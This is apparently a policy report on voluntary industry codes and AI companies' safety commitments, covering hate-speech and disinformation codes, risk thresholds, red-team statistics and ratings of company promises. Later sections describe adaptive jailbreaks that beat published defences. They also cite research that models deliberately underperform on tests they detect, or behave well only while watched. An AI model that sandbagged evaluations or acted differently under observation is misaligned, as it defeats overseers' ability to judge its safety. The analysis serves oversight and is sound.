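Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed a code on illegal hate speech with the European Commission in May 2016, and other platforms joined later. The main promise was to review most valid notices of illegal hate speech within 24 hours. To check this, civil society groups and some public bodies reported posts to the platforms over several weeks and recorded how the platforms responded. The Commission published the results.

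| Results published | Notices sent | Reviewed within 24 hours | Content removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 600 | 40% | 28% |
| June 2017 | 2,575 | 51% | 59% |
| January 2018 | 2,982 | 82% | 70% |
| February 2019 | 4,392 | 89% | 72% |
| June 2020 | 4,364 | 90% | 71% |
| October 2021 | 4,543 | 81% | 63% |
| November 2022 | 3,634 | 64% | 64% |

Speed rose most between the second and third rounds. In the same period Germany passed a law that allowed fines of up to €50 million for platforms that systematically failed to deal with illegal posts, so the improvement can't be attributed to the code alone. The reasons for the later decline are less clear. The platforms had become much slower by 2022, but they still kept the promise, since 64% is a majority.

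The companies couldn't choose which posts the groups reported, which made the figures more credible than a self-assessment. But the figures were narrow. A platform that rejected every notice within an hour would have scored 100% for speed. The removal rate has no obvious correct value, because some of the notices may have been wrong. Neither figure shows how much hate speech users saw.

A revised code followed in January 2025 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. Signatories promise their "best efforts" to review at least two-thirds of the notices from approved monitoring organisations within 24 hours. This target is more exact than "most" and slightly above the 2022 result, but far below the 90% that the platforms managed in 2020. Signatories also promise more information about how they detect hate speech automatically. The yearly independent audits that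 the Act requires of the largest platforms now cover compliance with the code.

### The disinformation code and its many indicators

The EU's disinformation code, which influenced the first draft of the AI code, went furthest in asking companies to report numbers. But its first version, from 2018, had no common indicators. The European Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's spending and policies, concluded in 2021 that this version had failed to hold platforms accountable.

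A stronger version in June 2022 had 34 signatories, 44 commitments and more than 120 measures. Companies chose which commitments to sign up to, then reported figures on what they had done ("service level indicators"), often for each EU country, and written explanations ("qualitative reporting elements"). The largest platforms had to report every six months.

In the first full reports, in early 2023, Google said it had prevented more than €13 million in advertising revenue from reaching disinformation sites in the EU in one quarter. Meta counted about 28 million fact-checking labels on Facebook in a single month. Meta's figure is hard to interpret because a high count could mean that Meta was vigilant or that Facebook had many false stories. It also doesn't show how many false posts had no label.

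Many answers were also missing or incomplete. The Commission publicly criticised Twitter for a report that was short of data and had nothing on its work with fact-checkers, and Twitter left the code a few months later. Stephan Mündges and Kirsty Park graded the large platforms' reports in a 2024 study and found that the companies complied only in part and often left out figures the code called for. Each company had dozens of indicators to report, so gaps were easy to miss.

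The signatories also paid an outside company, TrustLab, to measure disinformation on several platforms. In 2023 it searched the platforms in Poland, Slovakia and Spain, and found that disinformation was easiest to come across on Twitter. This small pilot was more informative about the problem than most of the signatories' own figures, because it used the same method on every platform and measured what users could find.

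Since July 2025 the code has been part of the Digital Services Act framework, so auditors check the largest signatories' compliance. Before then, several platforms withdrew from some of their commitments. Google, for example, told the Commission it would not build fact-checks into search results or YouTube. Companies became more careful about what they promised once somebody was going to check, much as they did with California's law and frontier safety policies.

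### What made the difference, and how far it carries over to AI

The choice between procedures and numbers doesn't explain which codes worked. Responsible Care and INPO both relied mainly on procedures, and the carmakers missed one of the clearest numerical targets any industry has accepted. Who checked compliance and what happened to companies that did badly seem to have mattered more. This judgement is tentative because it rests on five well-known cases that differ in many other ways.

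In the most informative cases, companies couldn't choose how their performance was measured. Factories filed their own toxic release reports, but the law set what they had to count, and those reports revealed Responsible Care's weakness when its self-assessments had not. Outsiders with power over the company also had to see the results, though the results didn't always have to be public (INPO keeps its scores secret). An auditor's report that goes only to the company's own board, as under the White House accord, would not meet that condition.

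The threat of law also has to apply to individual companies. A nuclear operator with a bad score faces higher insurance premiums and a regulator that can close its plant. King and Lenox, borrowing a phrase, call this regulator a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The carmakers faced only the prospect of a law covering the whole industry. The oil spill commission concluded that self-policing can supplement government oversight but can't replace it.

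Frontier AI resembles nuclear power in having few companies, any of which could damage the reputation of the rest. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* quotes the commission's view that an industry's viability may "ultimately turn on its lowest-performing members". But American utilities faced little competition when they founded INPO, and had little to lose by sharing what they learned. They have kept sharing even after some of their markets opened to competition, which is encouraging, though by then the habit was well established. AI developers would have to start sharing while competing hard, and some of what they would need to share about their models is commercially valuable.

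The United States has no equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for frontier AI, and developers need no federal licence to train or release a model. The European Commission has powers closer to the NRC's, but only since August 2026.

Measurement is also harder for AI. Factories and cars emit pollutants every day, so researchers could compare thousands of them, whereas the worst harms from AI would be rare and might have no precedent. AI also changes much faster. INPO's members took about five years to agree on common indicators for machines that run for decades, while the EU's AI code had to be drafted in only a few months.

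## Does a required process or a numerical target suit severe AI risk better?

A required process is the better choice for most severe AI risks for now, because nobody can yet measure them well enough to hold a company to a numerical limit. By Coglianese and Lazer's conditions, frontier AI calls for management rules, which require a process, because its results are hard to measure and its technology keeps changing. But a process depends on somebody competent to check it. Companies can also already count some of what they promise, and a numerical target can suit those promises better.

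### The case for required processes

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of writing a legal requirement. A principle states an aim, such as that frontier systems should be safe and secure. A rule specifies what the developer must do, such as test for dangerous abilities under a named protocol. Rules give companies more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they can quickly go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better but cost more to enforce.

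In practice, a broad principle works much like a process commitment, because a company under it has to work out its own procedure, write it down and defend it to somebody.

Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mainly with principles, having regulators and third parties watch closely how developers apply them, and building up regulators' expertise urgently. The requirements should probably become more specific over time. They base this on seven assumptions:

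- The risks are poorly understood and change quickly.
- Many safety practices are new.
- Developers are best placed to invent better practices.
- Developers' incentives don't match the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and information.
- Regulators are better at judging whether a company's practice is adequate than at writing detailed rules.
- Developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires.

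The assumption that a regulator can judge whether a company's procedure is adequate matters most. If it can't, the only judgment available is the company's own. The proposal was also for compulsory principles under close oversight, and the voluntary codes have mostly supplied the principles without the oversight.

Newer work supports the claim that the science is immature. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, reports no consensus on the state of the art in modelling AI risk, although the EU code calls for state-of-the-art methods. The nuclear industry has had such methods since 1975, when American regulators published a study that broke a reactor accident into smaller failures, gave each a probability and combined them. This works if engineers can list in advance how the machine might fail. Nobody can write that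 list for a general-purpose model, because people use it in settings its developer never considered and it can fail in ways that hide the error.

Timing is another difficulty. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that risk management standards expect an organisation to set objectives early and then refine them. But a developer may not know enough about a new model to set sensible objectives until it has studied the model for a while. A required process can allow for this more easily than a fixed numerical target can. American states seem to find the process-based approach attractive, since California's law has inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois, according to the Carnegie report that Ziosi co-wrote.

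### The case for numbers

A risk threshold is a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives a template: an AI system must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing X amount of damage by more than Y percentage points. Other industries have set numerical limits. Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year, and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

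All three also co-wrote the paper on principles, so the two arguments are less opposed than they look. They argue for risk thresholds mainly because these concern harm to society directly, whereas a capability threshold may pick out an ability that turns out to be harmless. Risk thresholds can also use the same units for hacking and biological weapons, so a company could see if it was working hard on one risk while neglecting a larger one. And if a company sets its limit before estimating the risk, it can't decide afterwards that whatever it found is acceptable.

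Supporters of numerical targets also argue that a limit on harm need not become outdated. It doesn't prescribe any safeguard, so companies can change their methods while the limit stays the same. Technical progress would soon make a pass mark on a 2025 benchmark obsolete, but not a limit on the yearly chance of a thousand deaths.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that predictions using words like "significantly" are hard to prove wrong. If a company instead predicts that AI will multiply the damage from cyberattacks by ten, and the yearly figures don't change, everybody can see that its estimate needs revising.

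In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) want a public authority to set an acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions it covers. A statistical test would then show whether a system meets that rate. This separates the political question of how much risk the public should bear from the technical question of whether a system stays within that limit. Under most frontier safety policies, the company answers both. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) objects to this arrangement because it lets the company under scrutiny decide which risks society should tolerate.

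There is also some evidence that good procedures don't guarantee lower risk. *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (2026) describes a stress test of the risk management framework from NIST, the American standards agency. In 57 responses the governance work was strong, meaning that it connected different levels of an organisation and had authority behind it. Only 22 of them earned full credit for plausibly reducing risk. But no response earned full credit without strong governance work, so the procedures look necessary as well as insufficient. (These are grades for plausibility, and nobody measured the risk itself.)

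Risk can rise even when a company follows its process exactly. Suppose each new model is 20% riskier than the last, and the process only requires the company to check whether the increase over existing models is significant. Every release might pass, yet after five releases the risk would be about two and a half times its original level. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" problem, and Google's comparison with competitors' models has the same weakness. An absolute limit would catch the rise, but only if someone could measure the risk.

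Existing policies mostly lack numerical risk thresholds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contrasts them with aviation and nuclear power, where such thresholds are normal. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company's policy at 10% on whether it states its risk tolerance in numbers. The policy defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but it attaches no probability to that harm.

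Koessler and colleagues propose much less than Levy and Perl want. They recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding about a model. They consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable for a risk threshold to settle a decision by itself.

### Three things a number could limit

"Numerical target" can mean at least three different things in this debate. The examples in the table are invented.

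| What the number limits | Example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A model's capability score | A model that solves 40% of a set of hacking challenges must have stronger safeguards | Who would misuse the ability, and whether they need the model to do it |
| The strength of safeguards | Filters let through fewer than 1 in 1,000 dangerous requests | How much harm an answer does, and how often an attacker can try again |
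| The probability and severity of harm | The model adds less than a one-in-a-million chance per year of an event that kills 50 people | Any direct way to check |

A capability score is the easiest of these to obtain and the furthest from what the public cares about. Inferring an ability from a score means assuming that the test resembles the real task and that the testers got the model's best work out of it, and either assumption can be wrong. Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* that OpenAI's model achieved that score on ARC-AGI-3 under the standard set-up. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 99.9% on the same benchmark. Whether the model met a pass mark of 80% would have depended on the software around it.

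A score can also be too high. The model got 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether it can exploit software flaws. OpenAI worried that exposure to old flaws could affect such scores, so it built new tests. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 39% on the version without historical flaws.

The next step, from ability to harm, depends on people as well as models. Murray and colleagues estimate the number of attackers, how often each attacks in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage from each success. These multiply. With 200 criminal groups, five attacks each per year, a 1% success rate and $20 million of damage per success, the yearly damage is $200 million. If a model with no safeguards raises the success rate to 3%, the damage is $600 million, so the model adds $400 million. (These figures are invented, and real ones would have wide margins of error.)

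Suppose the model also has a filter that blocks nine out of ten attempts to get its help. If each attacker tries once, one in ten gets help, and the model adds only $40 million. If each can try ten times, with an independent one-in-ten chance on every try, about 65% get help and the model adds about $260 million, although the filter's measured strength hasn't changed. A company could therefore meet its target for the filter and still badly underestimate the harm.

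There is little data for many of the inputs, so Murray and colleagues ask experts for a best guess and a range, then run simulations to combine them. They have also explored using language models as extra estimators, because few people know both AI and a field such as criminal hacking. Because the estimates are multiplied together, their errors multiply too. If an attack has five steps and the experts' estimate of each probability is double the true value, the result is 32 times too high.

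Koessler and colleagues worry more about underestimates, since a company that must stay below a limit has a reason to produce a low estimate. They suggest, as one remedy, asking different assessors about different steps. For a biological attack, one assessor might judge whether a model helps someone obtain a pathogen, and another whether it helps them release it. Each assessor then has less influence over the overall estimate and less idea of what estimate the company would like.

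Somebody must still choose the limit, and established industries offer little guidance. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly likelihood of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from one in a million to one in a hundred billion, a 100,000-fold difference. They think regulators have the most legitimacy to choose the limit for AI. That seems right, though companies already choose one implicitly whenever they release a model.

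### What a clean test record proves

Testers can measure a model's safeguards by sending it thousands of dangerous requests and counting its harmful answers. This works well for common failures but badly for rare ones, so safeguards may be harder to set a numerical target for than they look.

If the model's true failure rate is *p*, and the *n* requests are independent and represent what real users would send, the chance that it refuses all of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n*, or about 3/*n*.

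The last column of the table is the bound multiplied by 10 million requests. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses this formula to estimate from a test result how many failures to expect in use.

| Requests with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in 10 million requests at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
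| 2,100 | 0.14% | About 14,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 10 |

Showing that a model fails less than once in a million requests takes about three million trials without a failure. One failure raises the number to about 4.7 million. A person or a reliable program must also check every answer.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this arithmetic to eight common sets of safety tests, the largest of which has 2,100 questions. A model with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would pass a widely used set of 520 prompts without a failure 59% of the time. But Kaur also defends such tests against people who dismiss them. For a harm that occurs in 1% of cases, 299 trials without a failure are enough to keep the chance of wrongly passing the model below 5%. Companies could adopt targets for common failures now.

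The number of trials a regulator should ask for depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who must tell a model that fails once in 1,000 requests from one that fails half as often. If the regulator initially thinks the two are equally likely and considers an unsafe release a hundred times worse than a needless delay, it needs about 9,200 trials without a failure. If the higher failure rate is instead one in 100,000, it needs about 921,000.

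The 3/*n* rule also gives too low a bound for most real tests, because their prompts aren't independent. Test writers often produce many versions of the same request, and a model that refuses one tends to refuse the others. With 25 versions of each request and a fairly weak correlation of 0.1 between the model's responses to them, 520 prompts carry roughly as much information as 153 independent ones, so the bound rises from 0.57% to about 2%.

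The prompts may not be representative either. Kaur compared two popular test sets with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled each other about three times as much as they resembled the queries. This is weak evidence of how well they match real attacks, for which no large public collection seems to exist. Small differences in wording can still matter. Levy and Perl cite work in which minor rewording moved leading models between refusing and complying in 5% to 20% of cases.

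Methods that estimate rare failures with fewer trials may help. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) addresses the problem that 2,000 runs typically produce no failures, which gives an upper limit on the failure rate but not the rate itself. The method changes a model so that the failure becomes common, measures the rate in the changed model and uses it to estimate the rate in the original. This could save a great many trials, provided the failure rate rises predictably as the researchers amplify the failure. It doesn't help with an attacker who finds a kind of failure that nobody thought to amplify.

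### Attackers learn from their failures

An attacker who is refused tries something else, and one who succeeds repeats what worked and perhaps tells others. The trials are therefore not independent, as they would be if requests were drawn at random, and the model has no fixed failure rate. A weakness that appears in one random request out of a million could appear in nearly every request once people know about it.

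*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The developers of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The adaptive attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

Tests that use fixed prompts can also rank safeguards in the wrong order. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026), 8% of fixed attacks on a Llama model got past a defence that reminded the model of its safety duties, and 7% got past one that told the model to treat part of its prompt as data. Against an adaptive attacker, the rates rose to 16.3% for the first defence and 31.3% for the second. A company with a 10% limit on successful fixed attacks would have passed both, and might well have chosen the weaker one.

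Testers can imitate an attacker who learns from each attempt, but this changes how trials are counted. Kaur argues that a hundred attempts by an expert, each based on the last, count as one trial because the unit is the whole campaign. If ten campaigns failed, testers could conclude with 95% confidence only that a similar campaign would succeed less than about 26% of the time.

One good campaign can provide as much evidence as thousands of ordinary test prompts. Kaur's example is a campaign that would break an unsafe model nine times out of ten and an acceptable one only once in ten. If the campaign fails to break a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. An ordinary test for a 1-in-1,000 harm would need about 4,400 clean prompts to do the same. To know how good a campaign is, a company must first run it on a model it knows is unsafe. Developers often have such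 a model, according to Kaur, but almost none publish how often their testers break it.

Levy and Perl treat failures as random accidents, as aviation does, and don't claim to measure resistance to deliberate attack. That is reasonable for their example, a car's automatic braking system, but it means their method isn't enough by itself for biological weapons or hacking, where somebody is trying to cause the failure.

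### Tests that stop measuring

FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, shows how quickly a benchmark can become useless as a threshold. The best AI score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as the Chinese news site QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* If a lawmaker had set a threshold of 50% at launch, it would have seemed out of reach then and been meaningless 14 months later. The EU reviews its code at least every two years, which is often enough to update a reporting deadline but not a benchmark threshold.

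One objection to any published target is that companies will train towards the test. The usual reply is to keep some of the questions secret. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* explains that OpenAI, which paid for the benchmark, has 28 of its 48 problems, while Epoch holds back the other 20. Over two runs, GPT-5 Pro solved five of the 20 held-back problems and three of the 28 that OpenAI has. It did better on the problems OpenAI hadn't seen, so there was no sign that access had inflated its score. This is weak evidence because there are so few problems, but the comparison was possible only because Epoch kept some of them secret.

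Keeping a test's questions secret offers less protection if a company can take the test as often as it likes. A company that submits twenty versions of a model could keep whichever scored best without ever seeing a question, and part of that version's lead would be luck or a good fit to that particular test. Whoever runs a secret test should limit the number of attempts and replace the questions regularly.

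A model with a high average score can also be unreliable. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture, in groups of four close variants. They keep 432 of the questions private. On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly. When a model had to get all four variants right four times each, those five averaged 86%, and only one scored above 90%. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind the leader on single tries and 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure.

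A safeguard has to work every time, so these results are relevant even though the questions aren't about safety. They also show how assuming independence can mislead. If the best model's single-try score of 97.8% applied independently to each of 16 tries, it would get all 16 right about 70% of the time. It actually did so 92.4% of the time, because most of its mistakes fell on a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. That pattern would be bad for a safeguard, since an attacker who found one of those questions could rely on it.

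Scoring rules also affect the results. Kelly and colleagues count a refusal as a failure because the questions are harmless. If they had counted refusals as correct, Opus 5.5 would have scored 67.4% for consistency instead of 63%. In the stress-testing paper above, GPT-OSS gave gibberish in 6.1% of its answers, while Gemma gave almost none but failed to refuse in 14.1%. Whether gibberish counts as a failure partly determines which model looks safer.

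The most serious problem is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Kaur cites research showing that models can deliberately underperform on tests they detect. Suppose a new model breaks into other systems during testing half as often as its predecessor, but remarks twice as often that it seems to be in a test. The lower rate of break-ins may mean the new model is better behaved, or only that it is better at spotting tests.

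Running more trials doesn't solve the problem of models recognising tests, because even three million clean results would show only how the model behaves in tests. Kaur adds that if the target model recognises a test and the unsafe reference model doesn't, comparing them makes the test look better than it is. This problem weakens required processes as much as numerical targets, though it is often used as an argument against targets. If a model behaves well only while people are watching, a company that carefully tests, reviews and documents it will still write a reassuring report. Both approaches need evidence from real use, such as monitoring and incident reports.

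### Numbers that hold up better

Most of these objections apply to numbers that are proxies for future harm. They are much weaker against numbers that record what a company or its testers did. For example, checking whether a company reported an incident within five days doesn't require a risk model, and the check won't become obsolete as AI improves.

Another useful measure is how long safeguards withstand expert attack. A target might require that five independent teams each spend 40 hours without finding a way around the safeguards that works across many dangerous requests. This doesn't give a probability of catastrophe, and the testers may be less skilled or less patient than a real attacker. But developers could learn from the results, and two companies could compare theirs if they used similar teams. Each team could first have to show its competence by breaking an older model with known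 weaknesses, which is a simple form of Kaur's control.

*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) offers a related measure that takes fewer resources, the number of times a user must send the same request before the model gives an unsafe answer. It better reflects what a persistent but unskilled user does. The paper suggests that this measure could help set limits on use, so a company might block an account long before it reaches the number of attempts at which the company's safeguards usually fail.

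Scheduling revisions answers much of the objection that numerical targets become outdated, though Ziosi and colleagues list when to revise objectives as an open problem. A target benchmark score could expire after a year unless an outside body renews it. The company should not be able to change the pass mark between running a test and publishing the result. When a new test replaces an old one, running both for one round would also help, because otherwise a company could blame a lower score on a harder test.

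A risk threshold can be used to trigger a required process even when risk estimates are too unreliable to base decisions on. Koessler and colleagues suggest that crossing a threshold might oblige a company to tell its board or a regulator, or to test more thoroughly. The company would lose some time if the estimate turned out to be too high. An estimate that is too low could fail to trigger the process, which is a reason to set the trigger well below the level of risk that would be unacceptable.

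### Which promises suit which form?

The table gives a judgement for each of seven kinds of promise, assuming that someone outside the company can check the result whether the promise is a required process or a numerical target.

| Promise | Better form for now | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Report serious incidents | Target, in days | Easy to count once everyone shares a definition |
| Give outside testers access | Target, in days after a request | Easy to count, though choosing good testers takes judgement |
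| Reduce common failures, such as harmful answers to 1% of plain requests | Target for the failure rate | A few hundred to a few thousand trials are enough |
| Keep safeguards working against attackers | Target for expert attack withstood | A failure rate on fixed prompts ignores learning |
| Find out whether a model has a dangerous ability | Process, with test scores as triggers | Scores age and depend on the set-up |
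| Keep the risk of catastrophe acceptable | Process, with a published estimate | Nobody can verify a one-in-a-million limit |
| Stop work on a model that is too dangerous | Process, with conditions and a decision-maker named in advance | The evidence will be mixed, and waiting for an exact figure could take too long |

People who agree about the statistics can still disagree about the row on catastrophe. Levy and Perl's approach implies that an authority should set a limit and make companies prove that they meet it. They don't offer a test that could prove this for deliberate misuse, so a company would end up certifying that it meets the limit based on its own guess.

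Publishing a risk estimate without setting a limit it must meet would keep some of the advantages of a numerical target. A company would have to write down who it expects to carry out attacks, how often, and how much its model helps them. Outsiders could then challenge each assumption separately. If the company put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 100,000 for one model and 1 in 10,000 for the next, it would have to explain why a tenfold increase was acceptable, even if neither figure was accurate. The company might respond by publishing low estimates, and for rare events it could do so for years before anything proved them wrong. The separate assessors are therefore important, and someone other than the company would have to choose them.

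## Have AI companies done what they promised?

On average, companies can show that they have kept about half of the promises in the 2023 White House commitments, and the largest developers can show more. Ten of the sixteen Seoul companies published a safety policy by the deadline, if a draft counts. For many other promises, nobody outside the companies can tell whether they were kept, because the companies never promised to publish the evidence. Since October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have started giving a few outsiders access, on terms that limit what they can publish.

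### The White House promises, scored one by one

The most thorough check is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It scored 16 companies: the seven that signed in July 2023, the eight that joined that September, and Apple, which joined in July 2024. It split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. For example, the three indicators for the commitment on model weights were whether the company keeps the weights in a secure environment, runs a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to people whose jobs require it.

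A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own published documents showed it had done what it promised, and 0 if they didn't. The researchers used only what companies had published by the end of 2024, so leaks and news stories didn't count. They read each company's main documents, then used an AI search tool to look for more evidence on each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. Two researchers scored each combination separately and agreed on 75.6%. This is less agreement than it sounds, because roughly half the final scores were 1, so two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time. The whole team settled the disagreements.

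OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 76.7%, Microsoft 73.3%, and Amazon and Meta 66.7% each. Apple scored lowest, at 13.3%, or four indicators. The average score was about 53%.

| Commitment | Average score | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-made sound and images | 92% | Half the companies make neither, and most of these passed automatically |
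| Publish reports on models | 64% | All 16 reported what their models can do, but only 5 reported safety evaluations |
| Research harms to society | 55% | 12 showed that they do safety research, and 2 that they empower their trust and safety teams |
| Share information about risks | 53% | All 16 had joined a suitable forum, but only 2 shared non-public information with the government |
| Attack their own models to find weaknesses | 35% | 8 brought in outsiders, and 2 covered every risk the text lists |
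| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% | None showed support for helping citizens understand AI |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 8 companies scored zero |
| Protect model weights | 17% | 11 companies scored zero |

The weight security score in the last row is uncertain because the study gives an average of 17% in its abstract but 22.9% in its results. The difference is due to how Palantir was scored. The text lists it among the 11 companies with zero, while the detailed tables give it full marks. With Palantir at zero, the average is 16.7%. Either figure is the lowest of the eight scores, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met only two of the three indicators.

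The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body, scored highest. They averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten companies. Membership itself earned some of them a point, worth only 3.3 percentage points, because the forum counted as a place to share information about risks. The bigger reason is probably that the members are large developers with staff who write safety documents, and that the promises were drafted with companies like them in mind. Signing early doesn't seem to explain much by itself, since Inflection was among the first seven to sign but never joined the forum, and it scored 36.7%.

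### What a zero means

A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, not that the company broke its commitment. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that each indicator on weight security was met by at least one company, so others could probably disclose more without making their weights easier to steal.

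The scores can also be too generous. A company gets the point for describing a good practice in a document, whether or not it follows the practice. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some child sexual exploitation.

The scores are also an unreliable record of broken promises. The July 2023 text covered only models beyond the industry frontier, and the September version covered only models more powerful than the company's own best. The study scored each company's flagship model at the end of 2024, and some of those models may not have been covered. The study also has no measurements from before the companies signed, when some were already attacking their own models and publishing reports, so the scores can't show whether the promises changed anything.

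The researchers show that companies judge themselves leniently. Meta counted its public reports on models as fulfilling the promise to share information with other companies and governments, which would make that promise redundant. Salesforce took credit for paying people who find security flaws, without saying whether the scheme covers its AI systems. When *MIT Technology Review* asked the first seven companies in 2024 what they had done, six replied, and their answers showed more progress on testing and watermarking than on sharing information.

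The design flaw that Wang and colleagues identify is that the companies made their promises in public but nobody set up a way to monitor them or tell the public what happened next. They propose three remedies:

- Each commitment should state a specific goal and the evidence that would show the company had met it.
- Commitments should fit the company, or at least its place in the supply chain. Asking a company that hardly develops models to guard its weights makes little sense.
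- Companies should report publicly on what they did for each commitment, for instance six months after signing, and say what they changed.

The third remedy would help most, because the other two are of little use if the evidence stays private. It also requires little work. Anthropic already keeps a web page that lists its voluntary commitments and what it has done about each, although the page is the company's own assessment.

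### Who met the Seoul deadline

The sixteen Seoul signatories had until the Paris summit of February 2025 to publish a frontier safety policy. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Naver published theirs before the end of 2024. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta and Microsoft did so in the month of the summit. xAI published a draft just in time and said it would finish the document within three months, but took about six.

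The other six were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. None of them was among the twelve companies whose policies METR compared in December 2025, though two later signatories, Magic and Nvidia, were. Some of the six might argue that the code does not apply to them because they do not build frontier models, but that argument is weaker because they did not make it before signing.

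Reviewers have rated these documents poorly. The 2025 assessment of frontier safety frameworks cited in the discussion of risk thresholds scored twelve policies on 65 criteria, based on risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%, so the low scores aren't just due to some companies lagging behind others.

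### Three ratings and why they disagree

The best-known regular rating is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), last published in July. A panel of outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the leading scores on a grade-point scale where an A is worth 4: Anthropic 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

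The companies did best on sharing information, where the top grade was a B+. The top grade for safety frameworks was a B−. On "existential safety", which concerns plans for keeping control of very powerful AI, no company got more than a D+ and six of the nine failed.

The index also covers promises that companies take back, which the White House study could not. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reports that the reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. A rating that only compares conduct with the current text would miss this, and might even improve, since a weaker promise is easier to keep. The previous edition, announced for the institute in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), had criticised companies for the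 gap between what they said and what they did, but weakening the promises would close that gap without making anyone safer.

The third rating, Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, has 100 indicators covering subjects such as training data and computing power. Companies earn points for disclosure. In Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, for example, OpenAI can earn a point by naming the program that collects web pages for training and explaining how website owners can opt out. A company could therefore score well while disclosing practices that a safety reviewer would dislike.

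| Rating | Evidence | What earns a good score |
|---|---|---|
| White House study, 2025 | Companies' own documents up to the end of 2024 | Public evidence of keeping one set of promises |
| AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Public documents and companies' answers to a survey | Practices that the expert panel thinks adequate |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index, December 2025 | Companies' disclosures | Telling the public, whatever the practice |

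Because of these differences, the same company can score much better in one study than in another. IBM scored 95 out of 100 for transparency in the Stanford index but 53% in the White House study, where it scored zero on red-teaming (testing its own models by attacking them) and on protecting model weights. Anthropic scores higher than OpenAI in the AI Safety Index but one indicator lower in the White House study.

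That second disagreement comes almost entirely from the promise to help with society's greatest challenges, where OpenAI met two of three indicators and Anthropic met none. Without that commitment, Anthropic would rank ahead of OpenAI, with 24 of 27 indicators to OpenAI's 23. Anyone who cites either ranking as proof that one company is safer than the other is therefore relying on a particular choice of indicators. None of the three assessments certifies that a particular model is safe, a limit eWEEK notes for the AI Safety Index.

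### Letting assessors inside

All these ratings depend on what companies choose to reveal. Outside testers have also usually seen a model only shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do damage inside the company long before the public gets it. It also argues that some risks depend on a company's controls as much as on the model, so testers who see only the model will miss them.

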